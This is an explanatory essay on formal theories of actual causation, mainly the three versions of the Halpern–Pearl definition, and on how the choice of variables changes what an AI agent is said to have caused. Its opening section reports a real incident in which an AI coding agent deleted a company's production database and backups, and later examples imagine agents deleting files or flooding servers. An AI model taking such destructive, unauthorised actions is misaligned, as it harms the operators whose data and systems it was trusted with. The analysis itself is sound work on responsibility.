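# How the choice of variables changes what an AI agent is said to have caused

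## What an actual cause is and where variables come in

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about a particular outcome, as when one car's faulty brakes caused an accident. General causation describes tendencies. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, and it can be true even if we don't know what gave a particular patient cancer. Courts often need to establish actual causes because they have to decide who or what was responsible for past harm. The same question now comes up about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with real tools, such as a company's file system or cloud account.

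Most formal work on actual causes uses causal models, in which variables represent things that could have turned out differently and equations describe how some variables depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) describes this framework as the dominant one for both kinds of causation. The framework's definitions give exact answers, but only within a model, and the same definition can give different causes if the model uses different variables.

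In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with all the backups. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. If nothing else was about to delete the data, it is easy to say what the agent caused, because the database would still have been there without the call. The question is harder when a second process would have done the same damage anyway, as a much smaller, invented incident shows.

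An AI agent deletes a file at 09:00. At 09:05 a scheduled script runs to delete the same file, finds it already gone and stops. At 10:00 somebody looks for the file and finds it missing. The file would also have been missing at 10:00 if the agent had done nothing, yet it is natural to say that the agent caused its absence, because the agent deleted it.

### The incident as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each modelled variable, saying how its value depends on the others. Four variables cover the incident, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

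- A: the agent deletes the file at 09:00.
- S: the script is on the schedule for 09:05.
- R: the script deletes the file.
- D: the file is gone at 10:00.

Two equations carry the story:

R = S and not A

D = A or R

The script deletes the file if it is on the schedule and the agent has not already deleted it. The file is gone at 10:00 if either the script or the agent deleted it.

A variable is endogenous if the model's equations determine its value, and exogenous if its value is taken as given. R and D are endogenous. A and S must be too if they are to be candidates for causes, because Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, allow only endogenous variables to be causes or effects. The full model therefore has two exogenous variables, one for whatever led the agent to delete and one for whatever put the script on the schedule, and A and S copy their values. A context is the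 actual setting of the exogenous variables. Here both are 1, so A and S are 1, which makes R = 0 and therefore D = 1. If the equations contain no loops, as nearly all of this literature assumes, there is exactly one solution for each context.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, from right to left. Suppose an administrator restores the file from a backup at 09:59. Then D is 0, but nothing follows about what the agent did at 09:00. An operation of this kind is an intervention: it sets a variable to a value by replacing that variable's equation and leaves the other equations as they are. The notation for it is an arrow in square brackets. If M is the model and u the context, then

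(M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0] D = 1

means that in this model and context, if someone set A to 0, D would be 1.

Halpern and Pearl argue that their definition of cause is not circular, even though it relies on equations that already contain causal information. The equations hold generic knowledge (scripts of this kind delete the files they find), and the definition uses this knowledge to identify what caused one event on one morning. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, add that the equations do not depend on what happened. "D = A or R" is just as true on a day when the agent and the script both leave the file alone. They also hold that the equations can in principle be tested, since the world determines which equations are correct once someone has chosen the variables.

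### Where the but-for test fails

The oldest test for an actual cause asks whether the outcome would have happened without it. Hume gave a version of it in 1748, and Halpern and Hitchcock call the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. In the notation above, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both happened and there is some other value x′ for which

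(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

where ¬φ means that φ does not happen. The table gives the solution of the equations for what happened and for four interventions.

| Intervention | A | S | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0 and S ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ← 0 and R ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If A is 0, the script deletes the file at 09:05 and D is still 1, so the agent's deletion is not a but-for cause of the file being gone. The script's place on the schedule is not a but-for cause either. By this test, nothing that either program did caused the file to be missing.

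This is a case of preemption, in which one process brings about an outcome that a backup process would otherwise have brought about. In a legal example from Halpern and Pearl, two fires advance on a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives. They expect many juries to call the first fire the actual cause, although the second would have burned the house down anyway. In overdetermination, by contrast, both processes run to completion and each would have been enough alone, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both set a dry forest alight. The but-for test fails there too, but intuitions about the right answer are less firm. The philosopher David Lewis thought such cases were too unclear to use for testing a theory.

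Lewis tried to save the but-for idea by applying it in steps. On his 1973 theory, c causes e if a chain of events leads from one to the other, each depending on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two assassins, the second of whom lowers his gun when he sees the first pull her trigger. The bullet's being in mid-air depends on the first assassin having taken aim. The victim's death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up. On Lewis's theory, then, the first assassin caused the death.

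This repair does not work in the agent's case. Take the file's absence at 09:02 as the middle link. That absence depends on the agent, but the absence at 10:00 does not depend on the absence at 09:02, because if the file had still been there at 09:02, the script would have removed it three minutes later. The cases differ because the second assassin stands down before the bullet lands, while the script is still due to run at 09:02.

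### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed the most widely used formal definition of actual cause in 2001. It has three versions. The latest and simplest comes from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and Halpern and Pass (2025), *Causality Without Causal Models*, restates it with small clarifications. Let X be one or more endogenous variables and x their values. Under this version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in the model M and context u if three conditions hold.

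- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of endogenous variables outside X, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With some variables held at the values they really had, a change in X would have prevented the outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2, so the cause has no idle parts.

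The set W may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. The definition also lets us hold true facts fixed while asking what a change would have done.

For the agent, X is A and W is R. AC1 holds because A = 1 and D = 1. AC2 allows R to be held at its actual value, which is 0 because the script deleted nothing. If A is then changed to 0, the equation for D gives "0 or 0", which is 0, as in the last row of the table, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because A is a single variable and D would stay at 1 if A were not changed. Therefore A = 1 is an actual cause of D = 1.

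By the same test, the script's being scheduled (S = 1) is not a cause, because there are no true facts we can hold fixed under which taking the script off the schedule leaves the file intact. The agent does delete the file (A = 1), and as long as it does, D = 1 whatever the value of S. The pair "A = 1 and S = 1" satisfies AC2, since the file survives if neither program touches it, but it fails AC3 because A = 1 is enough without S.

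Holding R at 0 while A is 0 describes a case in which the file is there and the script is scheduled, but the script does not delete the file. The equation for R rules this out, so the test has to override it, much as if the script had crashed at 09:05. Halpern and Pearl describe such settings as the breakdown of some mechanisms with no change in the context. This raises the question of whether it is legitimate to judge a real event by imagining a crash.

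Halpern and Pass grant that the move looks ad hoc at first, but defend it with a lending example. Suppose a person's gender affects a loan decision by two routes, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. Someone who accepts the first route as legitimate and wants to isolate its effect can hold perceived reliability at its actual value and vary gender. In the file incident, A also affects D by two routes. The deletion removes the file, and it also keeps the script from removing it. The two effects cancel under the but-for test. Holding R at 0 blocks the second route, so only the effect of the first remains. Halpern and Pass describe the preempting event as a but-for cause conditional on a fact that is true.

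### How the original and updated versions differ

The earlier versions share AC1 and AC3 and differ only in AC2. In Halpern and Pearl's 2001 conference paper, which has the same title as the 2005 article, AC2 first divides the endogenous variables into Z, which contains X and represents the process leading from cause to outcome, and W, which contains the rest. The symbol z* denotes the actual values of the variables in Z. AC2 then has two parts.

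- AC2(a): for some settings x′ and w′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ.
- AC2(b), original version: for every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ.

The values w′ need not be the actual ones, which is the main difference from the modified version. An analyst may ask what the agent's deletion would have done on a morning with no script. But AC2(a) alone would also make S = 1 a cause, because the file's fate depends entirely on the script when A is set to 0. AC2(b) blocks this by requiring that the supposed cause still be sufficient for the outcome when any part of the process is returned to its actual values. If S is 1, A is 0, and R is returned to its actual value of 0, the file survives. S = 1 therefore fails AC2(b) with that choice of W, and no other choice lets it satisfy both conditions.

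The updated version of 2005 keeps AC2(a) and tightens the second part:

- AC2(b), updated version: for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ.

The updated version also requires the outcome to occur when only some of the variables in W are set to their imagined values and the others follow their equations. A counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl prompted the change. A prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. The first man loads, the second does not shoot, and the third does. The original version counts the first man's loading as a cause of death because, if we imagine that the second man shoots and the third does not, the prisoner dies only if the first man loaded the gun. The updated version also considers the case in which only the third man's action changes. The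 second man still does not shoot, so the prisoner lives. Loading the gun was therefore not sufficient for the death and no longer counts as a cause.

The modified version needs no second part. Every variable in W keeps its actual value, so returning X to its actual value restores what happened, including the outcome. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both of the others, so the modified version is the strictest of the three. Under all three versions, A = 1 is a cause in the file example and S = 1 is not.

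The three versions of the definition disagree about a forest fire when lightning and a match would each have been enough to start it. The original and updated versions call each one a cause, because the fire would have depended on it if the other had been absent. The modified version doesn't allow the other to be imagined away, so it treats the lightning and the match together as the cause and each alone as only part of a cause. The versions also disagree about a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a coffee that nobody has poisoned. The original and updated versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because the drinker would have needed it if the coffee had been poisoned. The modified version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to poison the coffee, and Halpern admits that intuitions may differ even about that.

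He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. The case for each version rests on how well it handles examples like these, and there are three versions because critics kept finding examples that the previous one got wrong.

### Where the variables enter

A model's variables supply the candidates for causes. Halpern and Pearl observe that if no variable stands for oxygen, or only an exogenous one does, then oxygen cannot be a cause of a forest fire, though someone investigating a fire on Mount Everest might well want to count it as one. The file model likewise has no variable for whoever gave the agent permission to delete, so in that model granting permission cannot have caused anything, however careless it was.

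The choice of variables also determines which facts an analyst can hold fixed. The argument that A = 1 was a cause relied on holding R = 0 fixed, which is impossible in a model without R. Halpern and Pass show the same dependence in a definition that doesn't use causal models. They say A is a cause of B relative to a language if the language contains a true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C had stayed true. In the file incident, C is the statement that the script deleted nothing, so the language must be able to express it.

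Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think the argument should be about which model better represents the situation, which is what people argue about in court anyway. Others find this dependence on the model harder to accept. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald therefore distinguishes two things a theory of causation needs, a recipe for reading causes off a model and an account of which models are "apt", meaning good enough for the recipe's output to count as true of the world. The three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition are recipes in this sense.

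### World models

An AI agent may also have its own world model, an internal representation of how its environment's state changes, including in response to the agent's actions. As early as 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of their surroundings, which they can use to try out an action before taking it. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no current consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, broadly defines it as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

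Both start from the same formal picture. At time t the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state follows with a probability that depends on both:

s(t+1) ~ p( · | s(t), a(t) )

The agent usually sees only part of the state. In the file incident, the state would include whether the file exists and whether the script is on the schedule, but a directory listing shows only whether the file exists. An action-conditioned model predicts what follows from each available action. A passive model, which learns only from watching, might learn that files tend to vanish around 09:05 but not what a deletion at 09:00 would change. The Shanghai team holds that passive regularities are not enough and that a useful world model has to predict how the environment changes under intervention. In a structural causal model, the equations make these predictions.

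Such a model can predict well without identifying actual causes. Suppose it takes full account of the script and predicts only whether the file will exist at 10:00. It then gives the same prediction for deleting and for waiting, and both predictions are correct. To conclude that the agent caused the loss, one would have to hold the script's inaction fixed, which requires something inside the model to serve as R. The model may not contain any such thing. Zhu notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment and may represent it at whatever level of abstraction is useful for prediction and decisions. In many current systems, the state consists of latent variables, which are coordinates of a learned internal representation that nobody observes directly, and training determines what they represent.

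## Choosing which variables to include and what values they take

Someone who draws up a causal model by hand has to choose its variables. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that some choices are bad. They think a critic can show that a choice is bad by finding observations or interventions for which the resulting equations are wrong, misleading or incomplete.

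### Three models of the deleted file

The smallest model of the file incident has two endogenous variables, A for whether the agent deletes the file and D for whether the file is gone at 10:00. The script's run at 09:05 is an exogenous fact, so D is 1 whatever A is. The model has no other variable to hold fixed, so A = 1 is not a cause of D = 1 under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The script is not a cause either, because it is exogenous, so someone who relied on this model would have to report that neither program caused the loss.

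If the model also includes S, for whether the script was on the schedule, then D = A or S. The incident now has the same form as the forest fire that lightning and a match would each have started, and the results are the same. A and S are each a cause under the original and updated versions, while only A and S together are a cause under the modified one.

Adding R, for whether the script deletes the file, brings back the four-variable model, in which only the agent's deletion is a cause.

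| Endogenous variables | Equations | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | D = 1, whatever A is | A is not a cause | A is not a cause |
| A, S, D | D = A or S | A is a cause, and so is S | only A and S together are a cause |
| A, S, R, D | R = S and not A; D = A or R | A is a cause, S is not | A is a cause, S is not |

The models with and without R predict the same D for every combination of A and S, because "A or (S and not A)" is logically the same as "A or S". Nobody could tell them apart by watching whether files disappear. Only the model with R allows an intervention on the script itself, such as a crash at 09:05, without changing the schedule.

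### A variable that separates the cause from its backup

This structure comes from a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Halpern and Pearl start with three variables, for Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the bottle's shattering (BS), and the equation BS = ST or BT. Suzy and Billy are interchangeable in this model, and it would fit just as well if both rocks had hit at once, when it would be reasonable to call both throws causes. So they add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

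SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Suzy's throw is now a cause and Billy's is not. In the file model, R corresponds to BH, and A represents both the throw and the hit.

Halpern and Pearl concluded from the example that, to argue that one event rather than another was the cause in a case of preemption, we need a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock repeat the point. BH is such a variable, since it is 0 if Suzy's throw broke the bottle and would have been 1 if Billy's had. They compare this to a murder trial, where the side on which the bullet entered shows who fired the fatal shot. In the file incident, the matching evidence would be a line in the script's log recording that it found nothing to delete.

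A critic may object that such a variable writes the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl take this seriously. They consider a different repair, in which the outcome has three values: the bottle is intact, it shatters as a result of Suzy's rock, or it shatters as a result of Billy's. This gives the right verdict, but they say it "borders on cheating", because "as a result of" already names the cause. They admit that someone could say something similar about SH and BH, and answer with a model in which the variables carry times. Put in terms of the file, with G1 for "gone at 09:01" and G2 for "gone at 09:06", it looks like this:

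G1 = A

R = S and not G1

G2 = G1 or R

Under these equations, a program can delete only a file that still exists, and a deleted file stays deleted. Both rules would hold for any two programs, so neither program is built into the equations as the cause. If we hold R at 0 and change A to 0, G2 becomes 0, so the agent's deletion is a cause, while the schedule still isn't. This difference comes from the order of events, which seems a good answer as long as nobody disputes the order.

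Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, points out that anyone who adds a variable must be able to make sense of intervening on it. If R were shorthand for "S and not A", setting R to 0 while S is 1 and A is 0 would be contradictory. R has to stand for something that can fail independently of S and A, as a script can.

The effect of adding a variable depends partly on which version of the definition is used. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, study the diagrams that engineers use to trace a system's failure back to the failures of its parts. Their example is a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish if it has power and either online viewers or the lock's operator raise the alert. Suppose the power is out, the viewers have missed the fish and the operator is paying attention. Under the original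 version, the viewers' lapse is a cause of the lock's failure to open if the model links these three facts directly to the lock, but not if the model includes a variable for "the alert fails" between the people's actions and the lock.

Caltais and colleagues prove that, under the modified version, intermediate variables of this kind don't affect which basic failures are causes. Their result covers trees built only from "and" and "or". R's equation contains a "not", because the agent's deletion keeps the script from acting, which is why adding R could change the verdict even under the modified version.

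### More variables can mean more causes

Suppose an administrator could have restored the file before 10:00 and didn't. Let B be 1 if the administrator restores it, and change the equation for D to "(A or R) and not B". Then B = 0 is a but-for cause of the loss. If a hundred other employees had permission to restore files, giving each of them a variable adds a hundred more causes.

Halpern and Pearl give the example of a plant that dies because Billy, who promised to water it, forgot. Vladimir Putin didn't water it either, and if the model has an endogenous variable for that, his failure is a cause too. They advise leaving Putin out, or ruling out the setting in which he waters the plant, because that scenario is too ridiculous to consider. But they would allow a variable for the owner's sister, who has a key and came by the house. The modeller has to defend such choices. For the deleted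 file, a variable for the employee on call is easy to defend, and variables for the other ninety-nine are not. The equations can't justify this difference, since each of the hundred could have restored the file equally well, so the choice depends on whom we could reasonably have expected to act.

### One variable or two

Halpern and Hitchcock warn against merging the two rocks' hits into a single variable H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The bottle then shatters whatever H is, and the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency. The same thing happens if we replace A and R with one variable for which program deleted the file. The values of a variable should logically exclude each other, and these don't. Both rocks might have hit, or neither, and neither program might have deleted the file. We need that last case to show that the agent was a cause.

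Splitting one variable into two can matter just as much. In another of Hall's stories, an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. Did flipping the switch cause the arrival?

- With one variable for the track, left or right, the flip is not a cause under any version, because the train arrives either way.
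- With separate variables for "goes on the left" and "goes on the right", it is a cause under all three. Hold "goes on the left" at its actual value, which is no, then undo the flip, and the train is on neither track.
- With variables for whether each track is blocked, it is a cause under the original and updated versions, which let us imagine a blocked left-hand track. It is not a cause under the modified version, since the left-hand track was clear.

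Halpern and Pearl defend the model with two track variables by arguing that it describes a different story from the single-variable model, one in which two mechanisms can fail separately. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer variables for whether each track is blocked, because both tracks can be blocked at once but a train cannot be on both.

Something that changes over time usually needs a separate variable for each time. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. If a single variable stands for "there is a fire at some time", the equations contradict each other, because he goes only if there is no fire, but if he goes, there is a fire. Giving the variable three values (no fire, May, June) removes the contradiction, but the equations then imply that starting a fire in June would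 make him go camping. Separate variables for May and June solve both problems. Likewise, a model of an agent that reads a database and then changes it needs one variable for the database before the change and another for the database after it.

A well-formed variable can also seem perverse. Halpern simplifies a case of Hall's in which B copies A and E copies D, and both A and D are 1. D has no effect on B in this model. But if we replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree and 0 otherwise, the equation for B becomes "B is 1 if X and D are equal". D = 1 is then a but-for cause of B = 1, because changing D while holding X fixed changes B. Hall calls this result silly. Halpern replies that it is silly only if the first model describes the situation correctly. For example, two pollsters might want to record how Betty and Edward will vote. One finds out Edward's preference, and the other learns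 only that Betty's is the same. The report about Edward really is a cause of what the pollsters record for Betty. So an objection to X has to be about the world, for instance that nothing in it responds to whether A and D agree.

### Which values a variable can take

An agent sends 1,000 requests to a server that fails if it gets more than 50. Let N be the number of requests. An investigator comparing the agent with an older version that sent 100 might give N only two values, 100 and 1,000. The server fails at both, so sending 1,000 requests is not a cause of the failure. If the investigator also includes the value 0, at which the server doesn't fail, sending 1,000 requests becomes a but-for cause, and so a cause under every version of the definition, even though the server and the agent are the same as before.

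Both verdicts make sense because they answer different questions. Sending 1,000 requests rather than none caused the failure, but sending 1,000 rather than 100 did not. Halpern and Pearl call such claims contrastive, and they credit Hitchcock with noticing that we can tell from the words after "rather than" which values the variable must have. People disagree much less about a variable's range once they state the contrast.

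The values chosen for the outcome variable also affect what counts as a cause. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in May, and the forest burns in June instead. If the outcome variable has separate values for no fire, a May fire and a June fire, the rain is a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire. Likewise, an agent that postpones an outage from Monday to Tuesday has caused the Tuesday outage but has not caused there to be an outage. Some outcome variables also leave out a relevant possibility. Halpern and Hitchcock note that if a variable's only values are "Jones dies just before turning 80" and "Jones goes on living", it has no value for the case in which Jones was never born, so the model cannot make Jones's birth a cause of his death.

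A model can't represent some rules if its variables have too few values. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. If the orders had conflicted, they would have obeyed the major, who has the higher rank. This is an example of what the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls "trumping" preemption, in which the major's order is supposed to be the cause and the sergeant's is not. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that if each officer can only order a march or stay silent, the model can't represent the rule about rank, because orders never conflict. Each officer's variable needs a third value for some other order.

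With two values, the case again has the same structure as the forest fire, and under the modified version only the two orders together are a cause. With three values, the major's order becomes a but-for cause, because the soldiers would have obeyed a different order from the major. The sergeant's order is still a cause under the original and updated versions, because they let us suppose that the major gave no order, but it is not a cause under the modified version. *What caused what?* (2017) notes this for a variant in which the orders are to shoot or halt.

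Halpern and Pearl are less sure than Schaffer that the sergeant's order is not a cause. They get that result under the updated version by adding a variable for the sergeant's "effective" order, which is blank whenever the major gives one. But they can also imagine a corporal who first checks whether the two orders conflict and, if they don't, listens only to the sergeant. Then the sergeant's order would be the cause. They think the story leaves out how the corporal decides, and each model adds a different account of it. The same problem arises when an AI agent receives the same instruction from its operator and from a user, and it is harder if nobody knows how the agent would settle a conflict between them.

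The values a variable needs depend on what else is in the model. A homeowner's front door is stuck and will open with a solid push but not a normal one. A variable P with the values "solid push" and "no solid push" is enough to explain whether the door opens. But he has also forgotten to switch off an alarm that any push will trigger. P is now too coarse, because "no solid push" covers both a normal push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which doesn't. Halpern and Hitchcock replace it with a variable P′ that has the values 0 for no push, 1 for a normal push and 2 for a solid one.

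A variable X′ is a refinement of X if each value of X corresponds to a set of values of X′, so that X has that value exactly when X′ has a value in the set. P′ is a refinement of P because "no solid push" corresponds to {0, 1} and "solid push" to {2}. Adding the officers' third value is not a refinement, because it introduces a possibility that the old variable left out.

Under the original and updated versions, whether one party's action is a cause can depend on what another party might have done. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only A's dumping is a cause. Under the other two versions, B's dumping is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms. It is a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79, because the fish would then have died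 only if B dumped too. Adding a candidate to an election can also change which votes are causes, even if nobody votes for the new candidate. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the votes for B are not causes of A's victory. With a third candidate, C, they are causes under the original and updated versions, because eight of A's voters could have switched to C, leaving 9 votes for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. A would still have won, but if one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied.

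These cases are a reason to use the modified version when judging an AI agent, because the list of things that other people and programs might have done is long and easy to dispute. But the modified version doesn't settle which alternatives to allow for the agent's own action, as the 1,000 requests show.

### Should causes be proportional to their effects?

The server would also have failed at 999 requests, or at 51, so "sending 1,000 requests caused the failure" seems too specific. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to bring the effect about but no irrelevant detail. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* illustrates the idea with a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. On a strict reading, the cause of the fall is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, not that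 it weighed 32.

James Woodward turned proportionality into a guide for choosing variables. As McDonald describes Woodward's version, changes in the cause variable should correspond to changes in the effect variable. For the server, this favours a variable with the values "50 or fewer" and "more than 50" over the exact count. The Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't determine this choice, because its minimality condition removes unnecessary parts of a cause but doesn't make an over-precise value less precise. If N can be any whole number, N = 1,000 is a cause, but "N is more than 50" can't be one, because a cause must be a single value or several values joined by "and".

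Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects to using proportionality in this way because, in McDonald's summary, anyone can satisfy the requirement by changing a variable's range. If N can take only the values 0 and 1,000, its value corresponds exactly to whether the failure occurs, and the over-specific claim passes the test that was supposed to exclude it. If proportionality presupposes a range of values, we can't use it to choose that range.

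McDonald has defended proportionality against another objection, that it conflicts with common-sense judgments about causes, by requiring a variable's values to be exhaustive (covering all the possibilities) and exclusive (not overlapping). The same requirement helps here because it rules out using only the values 0 and 1,000, which omit everything in between. The values "1,000" and "any other number" are exhaustive, but the second is ambiguous. Setting N to "any other number" might mean 10 requests, which would save the server, or 900, which would not. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* finds total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause in a study of health for the same reason, since it is ambiguous what raising it would involve. The values "50 or fewer" and "more than 50" avoid both problems. This doesn't fully answer Franklin-Hall, though, because what counts as exhaustive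 depends on what was possible. If the agent could send its requests only as a single batch of 1,000, the values 0 and 1,000 would be exhaustive.

In *Proportionality*, Woodward (2021) treats the requirement as a matter of degree and thinks a causal claim can be true without meeting it. That seems right here. The agent's 1,000 requests did cause the failure, but it is more useful to tell an engineer who has to set a limit that "more than 50" requests caused it. If the model also includes a bill that charges for each request, the exact number matters again, for the same reason that the alarm made a normal push matter.

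### Rules for a first model

These rules will not single out one correct model, and further variables may still change the verdict, but they avoid the errors described above.

1. Write down the outcome first, with its time and its alternatives. The agent's deletion is a but-for cause of the file's being gone at 09:01 and not of its being gone at 10:00, so "the agent lost the file" is too vague to test.
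2. List every process that could have produced the outcome. For each backup, use one variable for whether it was ready and another for whether it did the damage. If nobody knows the second value, look for the log entry that would supply it before arguing about causes.
3. For each variable, name an event that could change it while leaving the others alone, such as a crash or a revoked permission. If there is no such event, redefine the variable or drop it.
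4. Give the agent's action a value for not acting at all, as well as any lesser action that was a real option. Merge two values only if they make no difference to anything else in the model.
5. Include a person's failure to step in only if you could explain to that person why you asked about it.
6. Use variables that somebody fixed before the incident, if there are any. Halpern mentions an analysis of software errors that took its variables from the program's specification. An interested party will find it harder to tailor variables that existed before anyone knew what would go wrong.
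7. Report the verdict with its contrast and the version of the definition: "under the modified version, sending 1,000 requests rather than none caused the failure".

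## Deciding which variables stand for the agent

In the file incident, A stands for a single act, the deletion at 09:00. If the model had no variable for anything the agent did, the agent could not count as a cause of anything. An agent also affects the world through its general way of behaving, programs it starts and other copies of itself. An investigator has to decide which of these get variables.

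### Actions, policies, deployments and helpers

Leave the scheduled script aside and suppose that the agent checks a folder at 09:00 and again at 09:03, deleting the file whenever it finds it. It deletes the file at 09:00 and finds nothing at 09:03. With A1 and A2 for the two possible deletions, the equations are:

A2 = not A1

D = A1 or A2

The backup cause is now the agent's own later deletion, A2. The first deletion is not a but-for cause, because without it the agent would have deleted the file three minutes later. It is still a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, because they let us hold A2 at 0, so that the later deletion does not happen.

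The investigator could instead use one variable for the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. If the alternative policy is to leave the file alone, the actual policy is a but-for cause, and the investigator doesn't have to hold anything fixed to show this. The choice of model also affects which remedy looks effective, since changing the policy would have saved the file but blocking the command at 09:00 would not have.

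A third option is the decision to deploy the agent. In the script incident, let Q be 1 if the company deploys the agent, and let A = Q. If we hold R at 0 and change Q to 0, the file survives, so the deployment is a cause, and so is the deletion. Counting one as a cause doesn't make the other less of a cause. But if the investigator includes Q and leaves out A, the agent's deletion won't appear among the causes, and the same is true of the company's decision if the model includes A without Q.

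Suppose the agent writes a helper program to clean up files, starts it and shuts down, and the helper then deletes a file. In a model with variables only for the programs that issued delete commands, the helper would count as a cause of the deletion but the agent would not. Adding a variable for whether the agent starts the helper fixes this.

### Ten agents when three would have been enough

Ten copies of an agent each flood a server with requests, and any three would have been enough to bring it down. Let A1 to A10 be 1 if the corresponding copy acts, and let D be 1 if the server goes down, which happens if at least three copies act.

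No copy is a but-for cause. The failure goes away only if at most two of the ten copies act, so under the modified version each cause is a set of eight copies. Changing only seven would leave three acting, which is still enough for the failure. There are 45 sets of eight, and each copy is part of 36 of them.

Under the updated version, we may imagine that seven of the other copies did nothing. Two others still act, so the server fails only if the copy in question acts too. The extra condition also holds, because letting any of the seven act after all only adds requests. Each copy is therefore a cause of the failure.

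To measure how much each cause mattered, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause. For a cause it is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, it is 1 for each voter on the winning side. For the ten copies k is 7, so each has a degree of 1/8. In general, if n interchangeable agents act and m would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/(n − m + 1).

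The result changes if one variable covers several copies that act or hold back together:

| Variables for the agents | Modified version | Updated version | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| one for each copy | each set of eight is a cause | each copy is a cause | 1/8 for each copy |
| one for each of two teams of five | the two teams together are a cause | each team is a cause | 1/2 for each team |
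| one for the whole group | the group is a but-for cause | the group is a but-for cause | 1 for the group |

All three rows describe the same event. The individual figures can be misleading on their own, because anyone can lower them by running more copies. If 1,000 copies acted, each would have a degree of 1/998, but the group's would still be 1. The individual degrees also don't have to add up to 1 (ten times 1/8 is 1.25), so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill for damages.

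The figures also assume that the copies are interchangeable. If the attack needs a password that only one copy holds, that copy is a but-for cause with a degree of 1, while the other nine stay at 1/8.

Separate variables make sense if the copies can fail separately, for instance because they run on different machines. But if they all run on the same model, a change to that model would affect all ten, which we can represent with a variable P for the shared policy and the equation Ai = P for each copy. P is then a but-for cause with a degree of 1. Each copy's degree stays at 1/8 under the updated and modified versions, but rises to 1/2 under the original version, on which Chockler and Halpern based their measure. This is because setting P to 0 while holding two other copies at their actual value of 1 stops the remaining seven with a single change, so k is 1 instead of 7.

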